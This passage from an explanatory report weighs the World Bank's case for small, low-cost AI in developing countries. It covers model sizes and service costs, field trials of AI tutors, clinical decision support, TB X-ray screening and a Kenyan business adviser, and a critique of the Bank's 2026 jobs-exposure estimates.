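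The World Bank's rule of thumb is that models of up to 10 billion parameters need 2 to 20 GB and can run on a "phone or laptop computer". This works out at two bytes per parameter, so it assumes no quantisation. At that size, a 10-billion-parameter model needs a good laptop. Even at 4 bits it takes up 5 GB, more than the whole memory of a cheap phone.

An image classifier avoids nearly all of these problems. A model with five million parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up about 5 MB, which is the size of a photograph or two and about 1/300 the size of the quantised language model. The app shrinks the farmer's picture to a small square, passes it through the model and gets a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "healthy" or the name of a disease. Here too, developers usually take an existing model, in this case one trained on ordinary photographs, and train it further on leaf photographs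 that plant specialists have labelled.

Such a classifier runs offline on almost any smartphone. It is also easier to test than a chatbot that accepts any question, because a developer can show it 1,000 labelled leaves and count the mistakes. But its list of labels is fixed, so a simple classifier will still give its highest score to one of them when a leaf lacks nitrogen or has a disease that isn't on the list. A careful developer adds an "unknown" option and has the app ask for another photograph when the scores are close.

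### What phone-sized models can do

Compact models have improved very quickly. The Bank's World Development Report, published in August 2026, notes that the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a more than 140-fold reduction. The comparison is based on a pass mark of 60 per cent in one multiple-choice exam, so it measures ability only roughly and does not measure whether a model can advise a farmer. It also stops in 2024, and a model that fits on a phone at the end of 2026 is very likely to do better.

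The 3.8-billion-parameter model was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Its developers compressed its weights to 4 bits each, which reduced the model to about 1.8 GB, and ran it offline on a recent iPhone, a far more expensive phone than a basic handset. It produced more than 12 tokens a second. The developers reported two weaknesses that matter for small AI: the model was too small to store many facts, and it worked mostly in English. They suggested using a search engine to supply missing facts, but an offline phone can't reach one. A developer could instead store a small collection of documents on the phone, which would work for a crop manual but not for today's market prices.

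The World Bank's economists made a similar assessment in 2026. They judged small models good enough for many everyday tasks, such as sorting a benefits claim or flagging a suspicious payment, which need a fraction of the computing power of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time). Small models fall furthest behind on complex or open-ended tasks, and they fail more often in conditions unlike those of their training. Even an everyday question such as "My maize is yellow, what should I do?" can be quite open-ended, because the answer could depend on the soil, the rain, the variety and what the farmer can afford.

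Narrow tools also fail in unfamiliar conditions. When nurses used an AI tool to screen for diabetic eye disease, it rejected more than a fifth of their images because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. The tool also depended on a remote computer. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours. Running the model on a device in the clinic would have avoided the slow uploads, but the tool would still have rejected images because of the lighting.

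The offline design is often better for a health worker with a decent smartphone and one well-defined task. Answering open questions from people with basic phones is hard to do without a large remote model in 2026.

### One spoken question

Ask Viamo Anything is a remote service of this kind. Callers don't need internet access or the ability to read. The non-profit Digital Green offers a richer version, FarmerChat, an assistant that gives farmers free advice in their own languages by text, voice, video and images, according to IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026). Most voice tools follow roughly the same steps. For example, a farmer in Zambia might phone and ask in Bemba what to do about caterpillars in the maize.

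**Speech recognition** turns the sound into text. An ordinary phone call carries only part of the range of the human voice, and the farmer may be standing in the wind, speaking a local dialect and using an English name for a pesticide. Even if software gets 95 per cent of words right, it transcribes a 12-word question perfectly only 54 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 80 per cent of words right, it does so 7 per cent of the time. Many of the errors are harmless, but a wrong crop or a missing "not" can change the question's meaning.

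**Retrieval** looks for relevant advice. The service turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for passages from farm manuals, and picks the closest passage. It can pick the wrong one because of a mistake in the transcript or a gap in the collection, such as when the only manual on maize pests comes from a region with different pests and different approved chemicals. If the manuals are in English, the service has to match across languages or translate the question, and either can introduce new mistakes.

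**The language model** then writes an answer from the question and the passages. A model given the right passage is much less likely to invent a dose, though it still can. It may also write stiff or incorrect Bemba, or good English that another program translates badly.

**Speech output** reads the answer aloud. Few ready-made voices exist for smaller languages, and numbers and product names are easy to mispronounce. A caller can't reread a dose such as "15 millilitres in 10 litres", and has to catch it the first time or ask again.

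The sums below give the rough cost of a 20-second question and an 800-character answer. The speech prices are round figures within the range that large cloud companies listed for their main languages in 2025. The call price is an assumption, since tariffs vary widely.

| Step | Assumed price | Cost of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1 cent a minute | 0.3 cents |
| Retrieval | Almost nothing | Under 0.01 cents |
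| Language model, 2,300 tokens | 10 cents per million tokens | 0.02 cents |
| Speech output | $10 per million characters | 0.8 cents |
| Two-minute phone call | 2 cents a minute | 4 cents |

On these assumptions, answering the question costs about 5 cents, nearly all of it for the call and the speech. The model's share is tiny because prices have fallen so far. According to the World Bank, a million tokens of output at the level of the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in 2022 and a few cents in 2024. A frontier model charging 100 times the price in the table would add about 2 cents. Shrinking the model therefore saves a voice service very little money, and a better model may well be worth the extra cost if it prevents a wrong answer about pesticide.

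Text is cheaper than voice. Rori costs about $5 per pupil to run for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, or roughly 7 cents a session. That is a little more than a single question would cost on the voice service.

An organisation can also run the software on its own server, which costs more to set up but less per use. If a server cost $500 a month and a commercial service charged 1 cent a question for the speech and the model together, the server would save money only above 50,000 questions a month. PROMPTS, which has more than 3 million people enrolled, could plausibly get that many questions, but a district farm office probably couldn't.

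The prices also apply only if someone sells the service in the caller's language. For a language like Bemba, a developer may have to collect recordings and train the speech software, which can cost far more than answering the calls. The World Bank calls this a market failure because a company may never earn enough from adapting a model to an African language to cover the cost.

The current size of the language gap is hard to judge. The World Development Report states that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, but the test it cites dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker. It also mentions research from 2025 in which newer models gave increasingly robust results in Mali's 13 official languages with modest resources. SEA-LION, a regional model built for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes does better in them than the largest global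 models. The gap has probably narrowed most for written text in languages with millions of speakers, and least for the speech of small groups, of which few recordings exist.

At a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *How Small AI Solutions Are Creating Big Social Change*, one speaker listed a lack of benchmarks among four obstacles for such languages, along with scarce data, weaker performance and safety. Without a test set in Bemba, a developer can't say how often the service mishears a question, and a government buying the service can't compare it with a rival. Staff who speak the language can still check a sample of calls by hand, if someone pays for their time. IFPRI and Digital Green are taking a related approach with FarmerChat, in a project that runs until 2027 and studies how farmers and advisers use the tool.

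## What field trials of low-cost AI tools have found

Studies of AI tools may measure accuracy, use or effect. Accuracy is how often a tool is right on cases with known answers. Use is how many people take up the tool and act on its advice. Effect is how much the tool changes health, learning or income, compared with what would have happened without it. Even a good test set in a local language can't show whether farmers keep calling a voice service or harvest more as a result.

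Many studies measure only accuracy. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (2026) tested seven programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using images from seven countries. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues had doctors mark the answers that five language models and Kenyan clinicians gave to 507 written cases. Such tests are cheap and useful, but a program can do well in them and still make no difference to patients, for example if the clinic has no drugs or the staff ignore the program's advice. To measure a tool's effect, researchers usually run a randomised trial, in which they give the tool to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's results with those of the other participants.

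### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays reached field trials before chatbots did. It scores each image, and people with high scores get a sputum test, which is more reliable but too expensive to offer to everyone with a cough.

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults to three groups of nearly 500. One group got usual care, another was offered an HIV test, and the third got the HIV test plus an X-ray, which a program called CAD4TB read on an on-site computer. Within 56 days, five people in the usual-care group had started tuberculosis treatment, after a median wait of 11 days, compared with 15 people in the X-ray group, after a median wait of one day.

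Earlier treatment helps patients and the people they would otherwise infect. But there were very few patients, and the software was only part of what the X-ray group received. A radiologist also checked the images remotely and called people back if something looked wrong. Eight people started treatment in the group that got only the HIV test, so the X-ray may account for less of the gain than the comparison with usual care suggests.

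The whole package cost $19.92 more per person than usual care, and the HIV test accounted for only $3.58 of that. MacPherson and colleagues calculated that the package had no chance of being cost-effective over the trial's 56 days, even if Malawi were willing to pay $1,200 for each extra year of healthy life. A big reason was that tuberculosis was much rarer among the patients than they had expected. They had planned for 17 per cent of people to start tuberculosis treatment, but 3 per cent or fewer did in each group.

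*Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that took the X-rays to people's homes. Between 2022 and 2024, the researchers screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa with a newer version of CAD4TB. They tested whether adding a cheap blood test would save money by reducing the number of sputum tests, but the software alone cost less. It also picked out 69 of the 73 cases that either method found, compared with 60 for the software with the blood test. Screening with the software cost $20 per person and $5,454 per case.

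Everyone in this trial had an X-ray read by AI, so the trial can't show how many patients clinics would have found anyway. But nearly half of the 100 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had none of the main symptoms, and a clinic that waits for people to come in with a cough would probably have missed many of them for some time. The researchers also estimated that giving everyone a sputum test without any AI would have found more cases, at a cost of $6,961 per case, but the uncertainty ranges of the two cost estimates overlap.

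Even this narrow and fairly mature tool needed local adjustment. Scores depended heavily on the make of X-ray machine, so the team reset the cut-off for each country during the trial. 30 per cent of people in Lesotho scored high enough for a sputum test, compared with 9 per cent in South Africa.

### Tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori, the mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, is one of the Bank's favourite examples of small AI. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied it in 11 Ghanaian schools belonging to Rising Academies, the school network that created it. Five schools, chosen at random, let pupils use Rori on a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, and the other six did not. Pupils took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. On average, those with Rori answered 5.1 more questions correctly the second time,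 and the others answered 2.1 more.

Researchers usually convert such a difference into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, so that they can compare results from different tests. In Ghana one standard deviation was about eight questions, so a gain of three questions comes to 0.36 standard deviations. If 100 pupils without Rori were ranked from the lowest score to the highest, a gain of that size would move the middle pupil from 50th place to about 64th.

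That is a large gain for about $5 a pupil, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. The researchers randomly assigned 11 schools, then analysed the results as if they had randomly assigned 477 individual pupils. Pupils in the same school share teachers and tend to make similar progress. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in progress, which is plausible, the data would be consistent with gains from about zero to six questions.

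The Rori schools also lost 30 per cent of their pupils before the second test, and the other schools lost 20 per cent. The pupils who left had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not matter because they measured only the progress of pupils who took both tests, but that is true only if the missing pupils would have progressed at a similar rate.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of extra practice. Rori takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons with prepared questions, hints and worked solutions, and the language models help it interpret what pupils type and chat with them. An hour a week with a good workbook might have produced some of the same gain.

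The Bank has also misstated how much time pupils spent using the tutor. In the World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), a public question session, a Bank digital specialist said that pupils who used it "for an hour a day for eight months" gained an extra year of learning. Pupils in the trial used it for an hour a week. A ministry that planned from the Bank's version would set aside at least five times as much phone time as the trial did.

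The Bank ran its own trial of an AI tutor in June and July 2024, in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, the capital of Nigeria's Edo State. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 per cent of the first-year senior pupils invited, typically aged 15, were interested. A lottery decided which of them could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks. These pupils sat in pairs at a computer and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers gave them an opening prompt for each topic, then walked around and kept them on task. The other pupils got no extra sessions.

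Scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations in English and by 0.31 on the whole test, which also had questions about AI and computers. Winners also scored 0.21 higher on the regular end-of-year English exam. This result is the most persuasive, because the schools set the exam independently and it covered much more than the six weeks of sessions. For comparison, De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries that found a median gain of 0.10.

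The trial has similar weaknesses to the one in Ghana. Of the pupils who won a place, 36 per cent did not take the final test, compared with 50 per cent of those who didn't win one. The gain remained positive when the researchers adjusted for this conservatively, but it halved to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. The pupils with Copilot also got up to 18 hours of extra English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because tutoring in large groups usually does little, but they recommend a future trial that compares the chatbot with human tutors. In December 2025 San Martin and Sajid reran the analysis for the Bank and reproduced every table and chart, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't address weaknesses in the design.

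De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. They treat 0.24 standard deviations as a year and a half of learning, which implies that a Nigerian pupil normally gains about 0.16 a year. The programme looks powerful by this measure partly because pupils learn so little in a normal year. The researchers also project that a full school year of sessions would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. A gain at the top of that range would move a middle-ranked pupil ahead of nearly everyone else. Six weeks of data are far too little to support this projection, because it assumes that pupils would keep attending and learning at the same pace.

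The pilot cost $48 per pupil, or $9 for each additional one, and a full year would cost $124. All three figures are well above Rori's $5, although the Nigerian figures include staff and lesson development. The teachers may have been worth the money. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye which found that a chatbot could harm learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, and that careful prompts reduced the problem.

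### Business advice in Kenya

In Benin City, pupils who already had better marks gained more from the tutor, as did those from better-off homes. The gap was much wider among Kenyan business owners. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues in 2023 recruited 640 owners whose businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops. They randomly assigned 322 to get a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other 318 to get training guides from the International Labour Organization. They then tracked revenue and profit for about two and a half months.

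On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10 per cent among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median. Those who had been doing better may have gained more than 15 per cent, but the evidence for that gain is weaker. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, if the assistant had no effect, chance would produce a loss that large in fewer than one in 100 trials, and a gain that large in about seven in 100.

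Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, they used it differently. Weaker owners were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or buying more advertising, which could raise costs or lower revenue without solving the real problem. Stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their business. This explanation is less certain than the split itself, because the researchers had a different one in their 2024 draft, when they thought weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems.

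The result counts against the idea that cheap advice most helps people with the least expertise. Some other groups would probably do worse, since nine in ten of these owners had at least started college and more than a third were already using ChatGPT every week. People with less schooling could find it even harder to tell good advice from bad. Once built, the assistant cost only a few dollars per person, so a version with some help from a human adviser might still be affordable.

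### A second opinion for clinicians

The most thorough field tests of language models have been at Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means no concerns, yellow comes with advice that the officer can ignore, and red comes with a warning that the officer has to read before continuing.

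*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer errors of diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer errors of treatment. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

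Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model, and ten worked for Penda. The researchers also used language models to mark the notes. The models' marks showed 22 per cent fewer treatment errors, compared with 13 per cent fewer in the doctors' marks. This gap is a good reason to distrust studies that use one AI to mark another's work.

In a separate trial that followed between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 in the other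 group (2.0 per cent).

*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a Michigan Public radio story, reported that the trial found a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This matches the result after adjustment for clinic and officer. The odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Without adjustment, the totals could mislead because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the 16 clinics, and patients at some clinics may do worse whoever treats them. At one clinic only 24 of 353 patients saw an officer without the tool, while at another 585 of 675 did.

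The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, an ambitious target for a tool that only comments on notes. A co-author, Bilal Mateen, told the radio reporter that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's results suggest that a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

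In a sample of 2,000 visits, a panel of Kenyan family doctors rated the officers' diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when the officers had the AI tool. But prescribing for fever did not clearly improve, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

This may be partly because officers often did not use good advice. The panel judged 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The doctors thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 72 per cent of them.

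The model may still be worth running at 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, which more than covers the model's fee, though not the cost of building the tool and maintaining the clinics' electronic records. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so another trial would need to confirm it. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and an earlier computerised reminder system, so a tool like this might do more in clinics with worse care, although they are less likely to have the electronic records it needs.

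### Forecasts and advice for farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. Reaching that many farmers doesn't establish that the forecasts helped them. A forecast helps a farmer only if it is more accurate than what the farmer already expected, arrives before sowing, and leads to a better choice of crop or planting date. Measuring the effect on income also requires a comparison group, which is hard to find once a government has texted so many farmers. To create one, the government would have to delay the messages in some randomly chosen districts.

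With crop-disease apps such as Nuru, which diagnoses leaves on the phone itself, more has to happen before an accurate result helps the farmer. Some of the diseases they recognise, including the main cassava viruses, have no cure, so diagnosing them helps only if the farmer pulls up infected plants and can get healthy cuttings for the next season. For treatable diseases, the gain depends on the price of the spray and how early the farmer takes the photograph.

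Advice chatbots for farmers have more in common with the Kenyan business assistant. About a fifth of the owners in that trial worked in agriculture, and 7 to 9 per cent of the questions were about livestock or running a farm. One prospective maize farmer asked how to make more money without spending more, given local problems with pests and disease. A question like that has no single correct answer, and the farmer has to judge which of several sensible-sounding suggestions suits the farm. The FarmerChat project may eventually show how well farmers make such judgements.

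### Short trials and missing results

Researchers followed the Ghanaian tutor for less than a year, and the other trials measured results over days, weeks or a few months. These periods are too short to capture some benefits. A clinical officer at Penda told the radio reporter that AI Consult had prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. A 14-day trial would not count the benefit if this warning saved the child from heart failure a year later.

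Short trials can also make a tool look better than it is, because people lose interest over time. Mehmood (2024) offered business training by text message, without AI, to a random subset of 4,700 very small businesses in Kenya. After three months, owners knew more and had adopted better practices. After twelve months, these gains had disappeared, and nobody had looked at the material since the fifth month. Social scientists Mehmood asked for predictions had not expected this.

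Several of the AI trials had arrangements to make sure that people used the tool. Schools in Ghana timetabled Rori, teachers in Benin City supervised the chatbot sessions, and AI Consult runs automatically whenever an officer types. Even so, pupils in Benin City attended only 72 per cent of the sessions. Officers had to click to open an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Farmers or shopkeepers with a phone number to call have no timetable, so their use would probably fall faster.

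Organisations are also more likely to publicise good results than bad ones, and many of the results they publicise have no comparison group. Educate!, a non-profit that trains young people in East Africa, is developing an AI business coach. It reports that the incomes of those who got coaching and support on its platform were 62 per cent higher after its training course than before. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. In the Kenyan trial, average monthly profit among owners without the AI assistant rose by 28 per cent between the surveys before and after its launch.

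Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, has registered a randomised trial of an AI mentor for business owners in Kampala. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* is the registry entry for a similar trial in Tanzania, which uses voice-based training and a digital assistant. Both trials will be a useful check on the Kenyan result, whatever their outcomes. Public registration also makes a disappointing result harder to hide, because other people can see that the trial took place.

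Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the results. One of Rori's four evaluators worked for its maker, and Bank staff evaluated the Nigerian programme, with money from the Mastercard Foundation. The Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial at Penda, whose authors included three Penda employees and Mateen, who is now working to spread the tool to other countries. Still, that team published a main result that disappointed its sponsors. Two of the Kenyan business study's authors were paid contractors for OpenAI by the time it was published, yet it contains the most damaging finding. A financial interest is a reason to look harder at a study's design, and the Penda trial's design is considerably stronger than that of the trial in Ghana.

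### Which models produced the results

Most of the tools in these trials relied on large language models in distant data centres.

| Tool | Model | Where it ran | Measured effect on people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reading, Malawi | CAD4TB, an image classifier | Computer at the clinic | Faster treatment, in few patients | $20 a person, including HIV test |
| Rori, Ghana | Language models, not named | Remotely | Mathematics up 0.36 standard deviations | About $5 a pupil |
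| After-school tutor, Nigeria | GPT-4, through Copilot | Remotely | English up 0.24 standard deviations | $48 a pupil |
| Business assistant, Kenya | GPT-4 | Remotely | No average gain, losses for weaker firms | A few dollars a person |
| AI Consult, Kenya | GPT-4o | Remotely | No clear change in treatment failure | 4 cents a patient, for the model only |

If small AI means a compact model that works without a connection, only the X-ray software qualifies. It supports the Bank's case in one respect, since a narrow program on a local computer helped people get treated sooner. But it cost more per person than anything else in the table except the Nigerian tutoring, because the X-ray equipment, staff and laboratory tests cost far more than running the software. It is also an image classifier, so its success is little evidence of whether a compact language model, which none of these trials tested,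 could teach English or advise a shopkeeper.

The trials of the tutors and the business assistant only partly support small AI, even in the looser sense of cheap help that reaches people through ordinary devices. Rori and the business assistant worked through WhatsApp on a phone. The Nigerian programme chose schools that already had computer labs, and lost some time to power cuts and internet failures. AI Consult needs a clinic with computers and online records. The trials took place in areas that are poor by world standards, but not in those with the weakest connections and the fewest devices, where the Bank expects small AI to be most useful.

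In its 2026 World Development Report, the World Bank comes close to acknowledging the difference between the two kinds of model. It attributes the gains already visible in public services largely to "predictive AI algorithms", a group that includes X-ray readers and weather forecasts but not chatbots.

The models in these trials are also old by the standards of December 2026. Newer large models would probably give better advice, and a compact model from 2026 can probably match GPT-4 at explaining English grammar, though perhaps not at understanding a local language. Researchers can test directly whether the results would carry over. Penda built AI Consult by writing detailed instructions for a general model rather than fine-tuning one, so that it could easily switch models. It could give half its officers a compact model on a local server and the other half a large remote one, and ask the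 same panel of doctors to mark the notes. A sample of 2,000 visits was enough to show that AI improved the notes, but the difference between two models is likely to be smaller, so this test would need a larger sample.

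## August 2026: the World Development Report on AI

The *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* cites several of these trials as evidence. The World Bank (2026) published it on 4 August and said that AI could let developing countries make a century's progress in ten years. The World Development Report is the Bank's main regular study of development. The Bank's economists write it, but the digital and AI department co-sponsored the 2026 edition. The strategy that followed eleven weeks later took its reasoning on AI from this edition.

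### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank's argument starts with cost. Five American companies planned to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's economy produces in a year. The Bank concludes that very few countries can compete to build the most capable models, but it thinks most don't need to, because they can use existing models, many of them free to download.

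But importing a tool is often not enough. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. The Bank therefore advises governments to "adopt, adapt, and advance", in that order, and to put most of the effort into adapting.

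Adopting AI means using an existing tool without modifying it. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly used an AI assistant on WhatsApp instead of searching the web, because it gave them cheaper and more useful advice on matching lessons to their pupils' level.

Adapting AI means combining an existing model or method with local data, languages and rules. The developers of Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, started from an open model made by Meta. Predictive algorithms can be adapted too. Kenya's judiciary uses one to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which according to the Bank has made successful mediation more likely. The Bank's economists used a language model to classify about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 84 per cent were adapting existing technology for businesses or consumers, while fewer than 1 per cent were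 trying to advance it.

Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure that powers them. India's Sarvam AI has begun training models from scratch. In Malaysia, which spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips, the company SkyeChip launched the first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

The Bank uses this last category more loosely than it defines it. Another of its examples is InkubaLM, which the firm Lelapa AI trained directly in five African languages. Its developers call it a "small language model", so it was never near the frontier and can't have cost nearly as much as a frontier model. The warning about cost applies to the largest models, but in the dispute over national models, a government could wrongly take it as advice against training any model of its own.

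The foreword, by the Bank's chief economist Indermit Gill, also recommends using predictive AI in government back offices over using generative AI in direct contact with the public. This is reasonably consistent with the trial evidence, but less so with the Bank's publicity for small AI, which often shows pupils and farmers chatting with an assistant.

### The jobs estimates

Gill writes that developing economies have more to gain and less to fear from AI than richer ones. The main support is estimates of how many jobs AI could affect.

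| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become markedly more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 79.3% | 67.1% |

In developing countries, the jobs that could gain from AI outnumber those at risk by 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 in rich countries. Poorer countries look safer mainly because fewer of their people work in offices.

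The figures cover 137 countries and use an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The top two rows use the same scale, which measures how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do. The Bank treats occupations with high scores as likely to be automated, and those with medium scores as likely to be helped. A medium score means that AI could do some of the work and a person would still have to do the rest, so AI is more likely to help the worker than to replace them. The score doesn't show that the worker will produce more, and nobody measured a productivity gain for the 16.2 per cent.

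Gill gives different numbers in the foreword, writing that "less than a tenth" of jobs in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones are susceptible to automation. The first is vague but consistent with the figure of 4.5 per cent. The second is more than twice the 14.2 per cent given later in the report. It is close to 32.9 per cent, the sum of the high-income figures for jobs AI could automate and jobs it would help, so Gill may have counted both as automatable.

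### Scoring one occupation

Economists build these estimates from tasks. They list what people in an occupation do, rate how far AI could do each task, and combine the ratings into one score. For the ILO index, researchers used a Polish list of tasks, surveys and expert judgement. Another widely used set of scores dates from 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 rate tasks from an American database. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe its scale, which is simple enough to work through by hand:

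- 1 if a general AI system could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality
- 0.5 if it could do so only with extra software or a link to the organisation's own systems (or, in some cases, the ability to interpret images)
- 0 if it could not

The Bank opens its chapter on jobs with a call-centre worker in the Philippines who helps customers of an American bank. The time shares and ratings below are invented to show how that job might be scored.

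| Task | Share of time | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a customer's account | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Writing call notes and follow-up emails | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| Opening accounts and fixing card problems | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Calming angry customers and settling disputes | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.55** |

A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI will replace 55 per cent of call-centre workers, or even do 55 per cent of their work. The score also depends heavily on the weight of 0.5 given to tasks that need extra software, which is an assumption. It would fall to 0.25 if those tasks counted for nothing and rise to 0.85 if they counted in full.

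Mouchel and his co-authors found the same problem on a much larger scale. They had seven open-weight models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation, and compared the results with the 2023 scores. The ratings differed most on tasks that depend on software nobody has built yet. Their main index counted fewer exposed workers than the older one when these tasks were given the usual weight of 0.5, but more when they were given no weight. They write that "no data can settle" the choice of weight, and recommend that anyone using an exposure index for policy also publish the results under other choices.

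The next step is to sort occupations into bands by score and add up the workers in each band. An occupation gets the same score everywhere, so the results vary by country only with the number of people in each job. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of AI at work in 35 European countries, uses a similar index and notes the assumption that an occupation involves broadly the same tasks across Europe. This assumption is fair for Poland and Germany but much weaker for Poland and Niger, because an accounts clerk in Niger may well keep the books on paper.

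A deeper problem, clearest in farming, is that the scale measures time saved. A smallholder who spends 95 per cent of the time planting, weeding and harvesting would score at most 0.05, which would place the job among those AI barely affects. Yet farmers are at the centre of the Bank's case for small AI. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560. Deciding when to plant takes little time but can determine the whole harvest, and the score will miss that. The 16.2 per cent therefore probably leaves out many of the people the Bank most wants to help. The Bank's economists also note that the estimates cover only existing tasks and may understate how far AI could complement workers.

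### Why the IMF's figure is higher

In January 2024 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), wrote that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, with about 60 per cent affected in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. The Bank's comparable totals, which add jobs at risk to jobs that could gain, are 32.9 per cent for high-income countries and 20.7 per cent for all others.

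Most of the gap comes from where each institution sets its cut-off for counting an occupation as exposed. The Bank's cut-off classes about a quarter of all occupations as exposed, according to a note to its estimates. The IMF's economists ranked occupations by score and counted those above the median, so half of all occupations count as exposed however capable AI is. When the Bank's economists moved their cut-off to the median, they got shares similar to the IMF's.

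The IMF and the World Bank disagree much less about AI than the headlines suggest. Neither Georgieva's 40 per cent nor the Bank's 4.5 per cent is a forecast of unemployment, and comparing them is misleading because hers also includes jobs that AI would improve, while the Bank's covers only jobs at risk.

### What the scores leave out

Exposure scores are calculated as if workers can get and use AI tools. The share of jobs exposed to AI is only about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, far too small a difference to explain the gap in generative AI use. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labour markets in developing economies, cites an estimate that about 17 million Latin American jobs could gain from generative AI but are held by workers who lack adequate digital access.

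The Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about a fifth of small firms had used an AI chatbot, compared with about a quarter in the United States. Among firms of all sizes, 10 per cent used AI for more demanding tasks, such as automating a whole process, compared with 24 per cent in the United States. The survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, so it can't show whether or how most people use AI in the poorer half of developing countries, where more than half of all workers are self-employed.

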